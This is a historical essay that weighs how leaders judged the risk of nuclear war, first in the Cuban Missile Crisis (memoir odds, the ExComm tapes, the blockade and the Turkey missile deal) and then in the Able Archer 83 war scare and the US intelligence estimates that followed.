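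Soviet submarines could have started a nuclear war without a decision by either leader. On 27 October American ships dropped explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Hellman lists B-59 as one of three submarines with nuclear torpedoes that American destroyers attacked during the crisis. Forty years later, Americans learned from crew members' accounts that B-59's captain had ordered the torpedo armed. Ellsberg says that one officer overruled two others who were ready to fire it.

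Hellman thinks this incident alone justifies his estimate of more than 10%. He also says that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten such crises. The chance of surviving all ten is about 35% if each carries a 10% risk of nuclear war and about 11% if each carries a 20% risk, so his remark suggests a risk well above 10% per crisis. Blight and Lang think that if the crisis were run 100 times under the same conditions, it would end in nuclear war 95 times.

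The B-59 story has a weakness too, since it depends on old sailors' memories of a few frightening hours. Even if the captain had fired, the torpedo would have hit warships, and one or both governments would still have had to escalate to all-out war. Most people would expect them to have done so, but nobody can confidently estimate how likely that was.

The disclosures also made one part of the danger look smaller. Michael Dobbs, a journalist who wrote a history of the crisis, says in WUSF's *On The Brink* (2008) that by the end Kennedy and Khrushchev were "pretty much on the same side" and that the real risk came from chance events. When Soviet forces shot down the U-2, Khrushchev was so furious that he threatened to send the officer responsible to Siberia, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. According to a review on the History News Network, the author Theodore Voorhees takes both reactions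 as evidence that the world was safer than people feared.

Voorhees has a good case about deliberate war, but it does little to answer the worry about accidents. Kennedy's odds, as Sorensen worded them, were for a Soviet decision to go to war, and what historians have learned about Khrushchev suggests that they were too high. The accidents that Kennedy didn't know about should push the total odds of war back up. Allison's remark that later discoveries have not lengthened Kennedy's odds is therefore too simple, because some of them make deliberate war look less likely while others make accidental war look more likely.

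Not everyone revised their view. Bundy's one in 100 dates from before the disclosures about the tactical warheads and B-59. He told the Los Angeles Times that a conference in Moscow had not fundamentally changed his mind, but what he had learned there was that the Soviets had fewer long-range missiles than Americans had thought. Taylor died in 1987, before the new evidence came out. Bernstein reports that the near misses led McNamara to conclude that leaders can't manage such crises and must avoid getting into them.

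New facts can also change what people remember. In a later account held by the National Security Archive, Sorensen describes how the crisis might have turned into all-out war, starting with the Soviets firing tactical nuclear weapons. During the crisis, Kennedy's advisers had believed there were none in Cuba. Sorensen may simply have been updating the story for his listeners, but if someone had asked him at the time of that account what he had feared in 1962, his answer could easily have included something he learned 30 years later.

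### Reasons to shade the number

Hindsight bias should lower all these estimates, since everyone who made them knew that the crisis had ended peacefully. If it affected Kennedy, the odds he felt at the time were even higher than the ones he gave. But Hellman warns that participants sometimes had a motive to play down the risk and sometimes had a motive to exaggerate it.

The advisers' later views of the risk fit the advice they had given quite well, and those who called it small had mostly wanted to attack. Ronald Steel's 1969 review of *Thirteen Days* in The New York Review of Books lists Dillon, Taylor, Nitze and Bundy among those who favoured bombing the missile sites, and Robert Kennedy and McNamara as the leaders of those who favoured the blockade.

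Perhaps the advisers who urged an attack did so because they thought the risk was small. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) supports this, finding from the tapes that the advice of key ExComm members depended heavily on how feasible they thought Soviet nuclear retaliation was. But someone who urged the president to bomb Soviet troops also has a good reason to remember the danger as slight. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and we can't tell from the memoirs how much each contributed.

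Bundy and McNamara also had a political purpose. In the early 1980s President Reagan's confrontational policy towards the Soviet Union alarmed them, and they argued publicly that American conventional strength around Cuba, not nuclear superiority, had settled the crisis. A frightening memory of 1962 suited that campaign better than Bundy's low estimate did, which is a modest reason to think he believed his estimate.

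Sorensen's account is harder to assess. High odds make Kennedy's success look greater, and in 2007 Sorensen still credited the peaceful ending to skill rather than luck. Bernstein says that the memoirs by Kennedy's circle created an often false history of the crisis, sometimes through deliberate deception. Sorensen, the only witness to Kennedy's odds, later admitted that while editing *Thirteen Days* he had cut references in Robert Kennedy's diary to the explicit deal over the missiles in Turkey. He did so to make the president look tougher.

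Even so, Kennedy probably said something close to what Sorensen reported. Cutting an embarrassing secret is different from making up a quotation, and a remark that has the president gambling at even odds doesn't only flatter him. It may still have been a loose way of saying that the crisis had been very dangerous, like Robert Kennedy's comment, two days before his death, that if six of the fourteen advisers had been president "the world might have been blown up".

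Memoirs are good evidence that the people in charge thought they were running a serious risk. Even Bundy's estimate, one of the lowest on record, implies 2 million expected deaths if a nuclear war would have killed 200 million people. The memoirs are much weaker evidence of what Kennedy believed when he chose what to do. The odds he gave could refer to the evening of 22 October, when he announced the blockade, or to Saturday 27 October, when it seemed to be failing, and his estimate may well have risen sharply between the two.

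McNamara gave odds for an invasion, but none of the participants in the table estimated the chance of war if Kennedy had left the missiles alone or tried private talks first. Without such an estimate, nobody can calculate how much the blockade raised or lowered the risk of war compared with those alternatives.

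## What Kennedy and Khrushchev did in October 1962

Kennedy's tape recordings come closer than the memoirs to a comparison of the risks of different policies. They record his advisers arguing in the Cabinet Room about which course was the most dangerous, before anyone there knew how the crisis would end. The letters that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro wrote during the crisis also have the advantage of predating its outcome.

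On the tapes, people nearly always gave odds in words. The table lists some of the clearest examples. The 16 October examples come from Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the 19 October examples from their *The Presidential Recordings* (2001), and the 27 October examples from Bundy and Blight's *October 27, 1962* (1987).

| Date | Speaker | Event | Odds in the speaker's words |
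|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Dean Rusk | Castro breaks with Moscow if the Americans warn him | "One chance in a hundred, possibly" |
| 16 October | Robert McNamara | The Soviets respond with force somewhere if the US attacks Cuba | "Almost certain" |
| 19 October | John F. Kennedy | The Soviets seize Berlin after an air strike | "We increase the chance greatly" |
| 19 October | Curtis LeMay, head of the air force | The Soviets retaliate for an air strike | "I don't think they're going to" |
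| 19 October | Curtis LeMay | A blockade ends in war | "It will lead right into war" |
| 27 October | Robert McNamara | The Soviets respond with force somewhere after a full attack on Cuba | "Very likely" |
| 27 October | John F. Kennedy | The Soviets retaliate, possibly against Turkey or Berlin | "Very likely" |

The speakers in the table were judging the next step in a chain of events that might lead to nuclear war, and none of them gives odds of the war itself. The only number is Rusk's, and it refers to something he hoped for. Kennedy saw little promise in sending a message to Castro. On Sherman Kent's scale, McNamara's "almost certain" would be about 93%, but the response he predicted could have been anything from a blockade of Berlin to a missile attack.

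### Putting the air strike aside

Most of the advisers at first favoured some kind of military action, according to Sherwin's *One Step from Nuclear War* (2012). Kennedy leaned the same way. On the evening of 16 October he asked for plans for two possible strikes, one on the missiles alone and one that also hit Cuba's aircraft and air defences. He preferred the smaller strike because it was easier to justify and seemed less hazardous. The Joint Chiefs had agreed that afternoon that they would rather do nothing than hit only the missiles, since Cuba could then hit back with what was left. The larger strike they favoured meant roughly 700 to 1,000 sorties a day for five days. An invasion would also take 90,000 to 150,000 men or more.

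History News Network's *October 18, 1962* records the group's discussion that day of what a strike would lead to. President Kennedy expected Khrushchev to respond by taking West Berlin, where the American troops would fight and be overrun. Robert Kennedy asked what would happen then, and General Taylor said general war. The president asked whether that meant a nuclear exchange, and Taylor guessed that it would have to. The president then called a nuclear exchange "the final failure" and said the real question was which action "lessens the chances" of one while keeping the allies together.

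The next morning Kennedy put the same reasoning to the Joint Chiefs. LeMay replied that the Soviets would not retaliate if the United States made clear it would fight for Berlin. General Earle Wheeler, the army's chief of staff, thought a surprise strike, a blockade and an invasion together were the lowest-risk way to protect Americans from a missile attack. Kennedy and the generals all said they wanted the safest course, but disagreed about which it was.

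LeMay and Kennedy each had only one precedent to go on. LeMay relied on Lebanon, where the United States landed marines in 1958 and nobody resisted. Kennedy pointed to 1956, when the Soviets crushed an uprising in Hungary while Britain was attacking Egypt. This was too little evidence to settle the odds, and Kennedy went with his own view that no Soviet government could let the Americans kill a lot of Russians and do nothing.

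Abandoning the air strike almost certainly lowered the risk of nuclear war, and by more than Kennedy knew. He feared what would happen in Berlin, but Cuba itself was probably the greater danger. *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Dobbs, 2008) reports that McNamara told him on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet technicians on the island, when there were 43,000 Soviet troops. At the height of the crisis, Soviet soldiers commanded by a major moved nuclear cruise missiles to within fifteen miles of the American naval base at Guantánamo. Dobbs thinks that bombing the missile sites would probably have led to an invasion, which the cruise missiles were there to stop.

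### The quarantine

Late on 18 October Kennedy dictated his recollections of the day's meeting. He had decided on what he called "a limited blockade for a limited purpose", which would stop weapons and let food and fuel through. His advisers had wanted a declaration of war to go with it, but he refused because he thought it needlessly provocative.

Kennedy thought the blockade was risky. He told the Chiefs that the Soviets would probably blockade Berlin in return and blame him for starting it. But a blockade would unfold more slowly than an air strike and leave him decisions to make later, and he told them that "we've got to have some degree of control".

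Admiral George Anderson, the head of the navy, pointed out that a blockade would do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba and would give their crews time to finish preparing them, so Kennedy also needed a threat. In his speech on 22 October, he said he would answer any missile launched from Cuba with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union, and that the United States would not shrink from the risk of nuclear war if it had to face it.

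The quarantine was less risky than an air strike but riskier than a private approach to Khrushchev, because once both leaders had taken public positions, neither could back down without humiliation.

On 24 October Kennedy believed that the navy was about to intercept Soviet ships carrying missiles. Dobbs found from both countries' records that Khrushchev had turned those ships around more than 24 hours earlier, and that they were over 500 miles from the American warships. If Kennedy's estimate of the odds of catastrophe rose that day, it was because of a clash that was not going to happen. Meanwhile, other dangers were growing that he did not see. In the same week, the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, broadcast an alert one level short of war in uncoded messages. Sherwin interprets this as an attempt to intimidate the Soviets.

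### Saturday 27 October

By the morning of Saturday 27 October, Khrushchev had made two different offers. In a private letter on the 26th, he vaguely proposed to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a public message on the 27th, he also demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy thought most people would see exchanging the missiles in Cuba for the Jupiters in Turkey as "a very fair trade". He said the United States had tried to get the Jupiters out of Turkey the year before because they had no military use. Nearly all his advisers wanted to ignore the new demand. Bundy warned that the NATO allies would think the United States was selling them out for its own safety, and added: "It's irrational, and it's crazy, but it's a terribly powerful fact."

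Kennedy's reply comes closer than anything else on the tapes to comparing the risks with and without a concession. He said the allies did not realise that within two or three days he might have to attack Cuba, and that the Soviets might then take Berlin or strike Turkey. He predicted that they would reject the trade that day and wish they had taken it "when the blood starts to flow". McNamara said that they could no longer make a limited attack, because the Cubans were firing at American reconnaissance planes, and that an invasion would have to follow. Robert Kennedy asked what the United States would do if the Soviets then attacked Turkey. McNamara answered that they had to decide that before attacking Cuba, and that he wasn't ready to say.

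When the group learned that afternoon that the Soviets had shot down the U-2 over Cuba, everyone assumed Moscow had ordered it, Sherwin writes, though a local commander had acted without permission. The Joint Chiefs pressed Kennedy to bomb the missile battery responsible, but he refused.

Kennedy's refusal was less final than most retellings suggest. According to the National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he said at nine that evening that the air force should destroy the anti-aircraft missile sites if the Cubans or Soviets fired on American planes the next day and he knew the result of the United Nations' talks with the Russians by then. He also called up 24 air reserve squadrons, with 14,000 men, which the invasion plan required. These decisions lowered the risk that night but left it high for Sunday, although the second condition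 gave diplomacy a chance to finish first.

Another U-2 created a danger that no one had intended. Its pilot got lost on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole and spent about 90 minutes over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters went up to shoot him down, and the American air force responded by sending up fighters armed with nuclear weapons. Kennedy and McNamara found out about these fighters only afterwards.

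### The offer and the fallback

Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, persuaded Kennedy that Khrushchev might still settle for a promise not to invade Cuba, since he could then claim to have saved it. Kennedy agreed to send a letter on those terms. Blight, who edited the transcript, thinks Kennedy never quite believed the offer would be enough.

That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He passed on the promise not to invade and said the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey four to five months after the Soviets withdrew theirs from Cuba. The Soviets had to keep the Turkey promise secret, and only about half of President Kennedy's senior advisers knew of it. The offer lowered the risk more clearly than anything else the president did that week, because it gave Khrushchev something to gain by withdrawing.

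In 1987 Rusk disclosed what Kennedy would have done if the offer had failed. Rusk had suggested asking U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, to propose a public exchange of the missiles in Turkey and Cuba, which Kennedy would then accept. By Rusk's account, a former UN official, Andrew Cordier, had the text and would give it to U Thant only on a further signal. Khrushchev gave way the next morning, and the signal never came.

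If Rusk remembered correctly, Kennedy was prepared to accept an embarrassing public bargain before he would attack. But Kennedy gave up nothing by preparing the fallback, and nobody knows whether he would have used it. He said on tape that day that he would rather impose a total blockade than accept the trade against the wishes of Turkey and NATO. The National Security Council's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), the official record of the nine o'clock meeting, lists adding oil to the forbidden cargoes among the next steps discussed. A tighter blockade was therefore another possible way to put off an attack, though it would have kept the two navies facing each other.

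### Khrushchev's side

Historians rely heavily on Khrushchev's memoirs for his reasons for sending the missiles, and these have the same weaknesses as Sorensen's. He wrote that another American attack on Cuba after the Bay of Pigs was "only a question of time". He thought the missiles would prevent it, because the Americans could never be certain of destroying all of them and even one or two bombs would leave little of New York.

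Khrushchev thought that doing nothing meant losing Cuba, and he apparently thought that acting carried little risk. His defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told visiting Cubans that there would be no big American reaction and that the Soviet Union would send its Baltic Fleet if there was a problem. In September, American intelligence analysts wrongly judged that Khrushchev would not put missiles in Cuba because doing so would take far more appetite for risk than he had ever shown.

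His fear of an attack had some basis. Bernstein points to a year of secret CIA raids on Cuba and to American plans for large-scale military action. But the way Khrushchev protected the island added to the danger. He decided to add infantry to guard the missiles, then anti-aircraft batteries to protect the infantry, then tanks and artillery in case of a landing. The force grew from several thousand men to more than 40,000, with about 80 nuclear-capable cruise missiles and several dozen short-range nuclear rockets. Washington didn't know about the warheads for these weapons, so they did nothing to deter an invasion, but they made it more likely that an invasion would turn into a nuclear war.

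During the crisis, Khrushchev's letters were often more belligerent than his actions. In a letter to Kennedy on 24 October, he called the blockade "outright banditry" and said it was pushing mankind towards nuclear war. Sherwin thinks he was daring the Americans to sink a Soviet ship. By Dobbs's account, the ships carrying missiles had already turned back, so Khrushchev was avoiding a clash.

In his private letter of 26 October, Khrushchev compared himself and Kennedy to two men pulling on a rope with "the knot of war" tied in it. If they kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for anyone to undo. He put no number on the danger, but he described how it was growing and knew that both of them were causing it. The next day he increased it by publicly demanding that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy complained that Khrushchev had made the demand in the way that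 caused the most tension and embarrassment, since the Turks were bound to refuse.

That same night Castro wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack was almost certain to come within 24 to 72 hours. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. Sherwin thinks the letter convinced Khrushchev, already alarmed by the loss of the U-2, that he was losing control of events in Cuba. On Sunday Khrushchev announced the withdrawal over Radio Moscow because the usual channels were too slow. Soon afterwards he told an Eastern bloc diplomat that "we really were on the verge of war".

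In a letter of 30 October, Khrushchev told Castro that he understood the reasons for Castro's proposal but that it was wrong, and that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war. Castro had proposed a strike after an invasion had begun, and Khrushchev replied that this too would have ended in the destruction of Cuba. Khrushchev's withdrawal of the missiles reduced the danger more than any other choice either leader made, but it also did the most harm to the leader making it. Dobbs calls it humiliating, and it was part of the reason Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in 1964.

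### Three readings of Kennedy's conduct

Kennedy put the odds of war at one in three to even, which may suggest that he knowingly accepted an enormous risk. Some of what he did supports this. He made a public demand that he had no sure way to enforce, and on 27 October he was preparing for an attack that he expected to bring war to Europe. He also knew how destructive a war could be, having told the Chiefs on 19 October that the Soviets could already kill 80 or 100 million Americans, which he called the destruction of a country. He took that risk over missiles that, as he told the same meeting, added to the danger but did not create it.

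But after the first two days Kennedy kept moving towards the less dangerous options. He chose a blockade over an air strike, kept the blockade limited, put off retaliating for the downing of a U-2 and traded away the Jupiter missiles. On the Saturday he did this against the advice of most of his advisers. This fits a second reading, that he saw the risk and gave things up to reduce it.

It is harder to judge how much Kennedy was willing to give up to reduce the danger. He considered the missiles in Turkey useless, and he agreed in secret to remove them. He also waited until the last evening to do so, although he told his advisers that he had been talking about them for a week. During that week he preferred running the risk to making a public concession, so his concern about the danger had limits.

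Kennedy may not have been acting on a number at all. The tapes support this, since in the transcripts covered here he estimates the number of deaths and speaks of an action that "increases" or "lessens" the chance of war, but never says how large that chance is. Comparing risks in this way can be enough to choose sensibly between a blockade and an air strike. If the blockade looks safer and might achieve the same thing, its exact risk doesn't matter.

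Ranking the options isn't enough to decide whether to have a confrontation at all. Under the decision rule, that depends on how much risk the confrontation adds, so a leader needs some idea whether it is closer to 1% or 30%. The group decided on the first day that the missiles had to go, without trying to estimate this. Once in the crisis, Kennedy probably did reduce the risk, using comparisons that needed no numbers. But the high-risk reading is still plausible for the earlier decision to force the issue, which he examined least.

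### Could they have avoided the confrontation?

Critics of Kennedy begin with what his own side said about the missiles. When Bundy asked on 16 October how much they changed the strategic balance, McNamara answered "Not at all". Kennedy asked what difference it made, since the Soviets already had enough to blow the country up. Marine Corps commandant David Shoup wondered how to explain to the public why the United States would attack Cuba over a smaller threat than the one it had long accepted from Russia. The Joint Chiefs as a body disagreed with McNamara, and so did the government's lower-level experts, who believed the missiles would materially improve the Soviet position.

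Bernstein argues that even if the missiles had to go, Kennedy should have tried secret diplomacy first. Charles Bohlen, another former ambassador to Moscow, advised this in a letter of 18 October. He thought it was much safer and that the United States could still turn to other measures if it failed. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, urged Kennedy to make clear that missile bases anywhere were negotiable "before we start anything". Bernstein finds it hard to explain why the group dismissed the idea so easily. He also notes that hardly anyone at the meetings asked whether Khrushchev might be protecting Cuba or responding to the missiles in Turkey, either of which would have suggested terms for a private deal.

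Kennedy's defenders reply that leaving the missiles in place was dangerous too, an argument he made himself on 16 October. He had publicly said he would not allow such weapons, and he thought that if he then did nothing "our risks increase". Three days later he predicted that the Soviets would put pressure on Berlin once all the missiles were ready and he could no longer do anything about Cuba. Taylor added that the missiles might one day fall into Castro's hands. McNamara also thought that talks could rule out force later, because the missiles might be ready to fire by then and attacking them would be too dangerous.

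This is a good answer to anyone who thinks doing nothing carried no risk. The size of that risk depends mostly on whether Khrushchev intended to use the missiles as leverage over Berlin. Dixit and colleagues say he was planning an ultimatum, while Bernstein considers the evidence for a Berlin motive weak. Kennedy also faced a political risk. After the Bay of Pigs he had written to an adviser that he doubted his presidency could survive another such catastrophe, and he may have been thinking partly of that when he spoke of "our risks".

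The defenders' argument doesn't show that a public blockade was better than a private approach. Kennedy expected the squeeze on Berlin in two or three months, so he had a few weeks to spare. He feared that the newspapers would find out, although Taylor thought the government could pass off any reports as rumours. Khrushchev might also have used the time to announce the base himself, and Wheeler warned the president that once he did, Soviet prestige would be at stake. That was a real reason to act fast, but Kennedy's speech also put the prestige of both countries at stake.

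Dobbs writes that it is hard to quarrel with the choice of a blockade over an air strike, and few critics do. The case for trying Bohlen's approach first seems stronger than the case against it. If it had failed, Kennedy would have faced much the same choice some days later, with more missiles ready. Its odds of success are unknown because no adviser pushed the idea hard enough to make the others estimate them.

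### What the tapes leave out

The recordings are unusually frank because almost nobody knew about them. According to Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, only the president and possibly his brother did. The recordings are therefore better evidence of what McNamara or LeMay believed than of what Kennedy believed, since Kennedy knew he was being recorded and could have chosen his words with historians in mind.

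Kennedy also did some of the most important things off tape. Dobbs notes that the 43 hours of recordings mostly leave out his most confidential talks with his brother. Robert Kennedy made the Turkish offer in a private meeting with Dobrynin, and the evidence for the U Thant plan is Rusk's account, given 25 years later. If the president told his brother that he thought the odds of war were one in three, the tapes probably would not include it.

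The transcripts are incomplete and may contain errors. In *Off-the-Record Meeting on Cuba* (1962), a transcript now among the CIA's papers, the Kennedy Library's transcribers warned readers to check every quotation against the audio. Bundy, who had been one of the main speakers against the Turkish trade, transcribed the 27 October tapes himself and did not claim to be an expert transcriber. Censors cut some passages for security reasons, and about a minute of the 16 October discussion is missing because someone was changing the reel. The Joint Chiefs' transcripts of their own meetings were apparently destroyed after a researcher took notes from them in 1976.

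Even a complete recording would capture only what people said while trying to win an argument. LeMay had a reason to make the blockade sound hopeless, and Kennedy had a reason on 27 October to make war sound close, because he was trying to persuade his advisers to accept a trade. When he told them that Soviet retaliation was "very likely", he may have been giving his honest estimate or pushing them towards the choice he had already made.

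## Able Archer 83, a war scare with no odds on record

In November 1983 NATO staffs in Western Europe rehearsed a nuclear war, and parts of the Soviet air force went on an unusual alert in response. Kennedy and his advisers knew in October 1962 that they were managing a crisis, but the leaders in Washington in 1983 learned of the alert only afterwards. The main declassified records contain no estimate of the chance of war from Ronald Reagan, Margaret Thatcher, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov or any of their staffs. Much of the Soviet record is still secret and may contain one.

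### The Soviet watch for an attack

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, told its officers that the new Reagan government was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB then gave top priority to a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the programme in detail. The Board drew partly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain and defected in 1985.

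In February 1983 KGB headquarters told its offices in NATO countries that an attack might come seven to ten days after the West's preliminary decision to launch one. It ordered them to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. When the London office passed on news of a local blood-donor campaign, Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. None of the political officers in London who worked on RYaN believed an attack was close, but they kept sending whatever they could find. Their reports added to Moscow's fears of an attack.

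New American missiles made those fears worse. Soviet planners calculated that the Pershing II, due to arrive in West Germany late in 1983, would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. They overestimated its range, and it could not have reached Moscow from the planned sites. Soviet doctrine also held that launching massed nuclear strikes first gave a side an overwhelming advantage, so a false alarm could have led to a Soviet attack.

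From 1979 the KGB ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. The model contained 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and the KGB reportedly sent the results to the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, once a month. KGB experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 its score had fallen to 45. Nobody can convert that score into a probability of attack. The scale was also based on the assumption that the Americans would be tempted to strike once they were far enough ahead. The Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the model.

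### The exercise and the alert

Able Archer was a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the steps for authorising the use of nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, at the end of the larger Autumn Forge manoeuvres. The scenario moved gradually from conventional to nuclear war. According to the after-action report, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Able Archer 83 War Scare* (2013), NATO's players first requested limited use of nuclear weapons. On the afternoon of 10 November they won approval for follow-on strikes, which they carried out on paper the next morning, when the exercise ended.

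The 1983 exercise had at least four features that earlier ones lacked, according to the National Security Archive (2013). British intelligence reported that NATO had changed its message formats and that its forces now moved on paper from normal readiness through each stage of alert, instead of starting at the highest stage as before. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that American planes had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe in radio silence during Autumn Forge, and that participants several times mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes". Warsaw Pact planners had a particular reason to notice all this, because their own war games always had NATO attacking under cover of a large exercise.

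The Soviet response went well beyond the usual increase in spying. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reported that Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Air units stopped all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many planes as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November the KGB asked its offices in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases and look for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The alert ended by 11 November.

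There were also signs that Moscow did not expect a war. American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation of Warsaw Pact armies. The halt in flying overlapped with the Soviet holiday for the 1917 revolution, which is one reason analysts did not find it strange at first.

### Deciding without a number

No American leader chose to accept the risk of Able Archer, because none knew the risk existed. The president's daily intelligence briefing mentioned neither the exercise nor the Soviet reaction to it. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later told the Board that he could not remember hearing about Able Archer. American analysts did not learn the extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise.

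That left the decision to officers in Europe. Major General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces there, saw signs that Soviet air units had raised their readiness and advised against raising American readiness in response. A higher American alert could have looked like the start of an attack if the Soviets feared one, but waiting could have left American aircraft exposed on the ground if the Soviets were preparing to attack. Perroots didn't know how likely either was. The Board called the advice "fortuitous, if ill-informed" and said that officers had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them what changes in Soviet thinking might mean.

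On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He also wanted a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory televised speech in which he called reducing the risk of war his first priority and asked for a serious dialogue with the Soviet Union.

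Able Archer may have had little to do with this change. The diary entry, as the National Security Archive quotes it, doesn't mention the exercise. McFarlane recalled telling Reagan about Gordievsky's reports in many conversations during 1983 and early 1984. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* says Reagan was also briefed on the nuclear war plans around this time, and learned that even a winnable war would kill at least 60 million people. He had also watched a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war.

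McFarlane remembered Reagan's attitude differently. In a 1988 memorandum, he wrote that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid, which the Americans could not let bother them, or faking fear to intimidate them, and that both were reasons to ignore their apparent fear. The diary is better evidence, because Reagan wrote it at the time. The view McFarlane described is also mistaken, because if the Soviets truly feared an attack, the danger was real whether or not their fear was reasonable.

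Thatcher's government took the Soviet fears more seriously. Early in 1984 the British ambassador raised them with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official. The department's intelligence bureau had given Eagleburger a sceptical account meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office just wanted Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles.

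The list below gives the words people on both sides used to describe the danger. The Andropov entry comes from the National Security Archive's *Able Archer 83 Onsite Finding Aid* (2014).

| Date | Speaker | What the words described | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | Yuri Andropov, to the American envoy Averell Harriman | Nuclear war through "miscalculation" | The dangerous "red line" |
| November 1983 | Grigory Romanov, Politburo member | The international situation | "White hot, thoroughly white hot" |
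| January 1984 | Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of KGB foreign intelligence | The threat of nuclear war | "Dangerous proportions" |
| May 1984 | American intelligence analysts | Soviet leaders seriously worried about imminent nuclear war | "Very low probability" |
| June 1984 | Ronald Reagan, as McFarlane recalled | A list of Soviet war preparations | "Really scary" |
| Summer 1984 | Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet general, as a source reported | War | "Imminent" |

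Only the analysts' phrase expresses a probability, and that probability is about what Soviet leaders believed. Andropov's warning, given five months before the exercise, comes closest to describing the danger that historians now worry about.

### The 1984 estimate

The American intelligence agencies first gave a joint judgment on the war scare in a secret estimate of May 1984, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities*. They wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. They considered Soviet war talk mostly propaganda meant to discredit American policy and stir up peace movements. Moscow had also raised the readiness of only some air units, which they took as evidence that it did not expect a NATO attack.

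The body of the estimate was less certain than the summary. In it, the analysts wrote of a "very low probability" that the top leaders were seriously worried. On Sherman Kent's scale the nearest phrase is "almost certainly not", or about 7%. They thought it conceivable that the propaganda reflected real fear, and admitted that they knew too little about the leaders' state of mind, how the Kremlin made decisions, and how the Soviets interpreted American exercises. Anyone judging whether the Soviets were afraid would need to know these things. The analysts still said they were confident, a kind of overconfidence common among officials.

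In June William Casey, the director of central intelligence, interpreted the evidence differently in a memorandum to Reagan. He pointed out that the Soviets had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, converted tractor factories to make tanks and kept soldiers in service longer. He thought the expense of these measures made the Soviet expressions of concern more believable. Economists call such an action a costly signal, because someone who did not hold the belief would be unlikely to take it. But a government that expected years of rivalry with a stronger opponent might have taken the same measures, so they are better evidence of general fear than of a belief that an attack was coming in November 1983.

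McFarlane said that Reagan found the memorandum "really scary", but McFarlane himself doubted that the Soviet fear was genuine and asked for a new estimate. In August the agencies repeated their May conclusion in almost the same words.

### Perroots's complaint and the 1990 report

Gordievsky's defection in 1985 brought documents from KGB headquarters, and American opinion slowly shifted. By 1988 the agencies accepted that high-level political concern had led to RYaN, but they put this in an annex that few policymakers could see. In January 1989 Perroots, by then a lieutenant general about to retire as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, sent senior officials a letter of complaint.

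Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, described the exercise's setting as "relatively benign". But signals intelligence had shown that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, was making "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had responded with a precautionary alert of their own. The agencies had long claimed that they would have detected a real Soviet alert, which Perroots thought might be "whistling through the graveyard".

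Two senior CIA officials conceded in reply that another officer in Perroots's position might have recommended such an alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". Fritz Ermarth, who had written the 1984 estimate and chaired the council that produced the joint estimates, was less troubled. He wrote that "the failing here was not grave".

The Board investigated the complaint, reading hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews. In February 1990 it rejected the 1984 judgment. It had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It concluded that in 1983 the Americans might have inadvertently put relations between the two countries "on a hair trigger".

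The Board objected even more to the way the analysts had reached their conclusion. They had settled on one explanation and explained away facts that did not fit. The Board wanted them to set out each plausible explanation, such as propaganda, a power struggle in the Kremlin or genuine fear, and weigh it by its rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and by the damage to the United States if it were wrongly rejected. The Board accepted that in 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle the most likely explanation, though it believed this would have been a mistake. But wrongly dismissing genuine fear would have been more dangerous than wrongly dismissing either of the others.

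Suppose an analyst had put the chance that the fear was genuine at 10%, and the chance that a provocative exercise would start a nuclear war if it was at 1%. The chance of war would be one in 1,000. If the war killed 200 million people, the expected toll would be 200,000 deaths, a strong reason to make an exercise less provocative even though the fear is probably not real. The 1984 analysts could therefore have been right about the "very low probability" without that being a reason to carry on as before.

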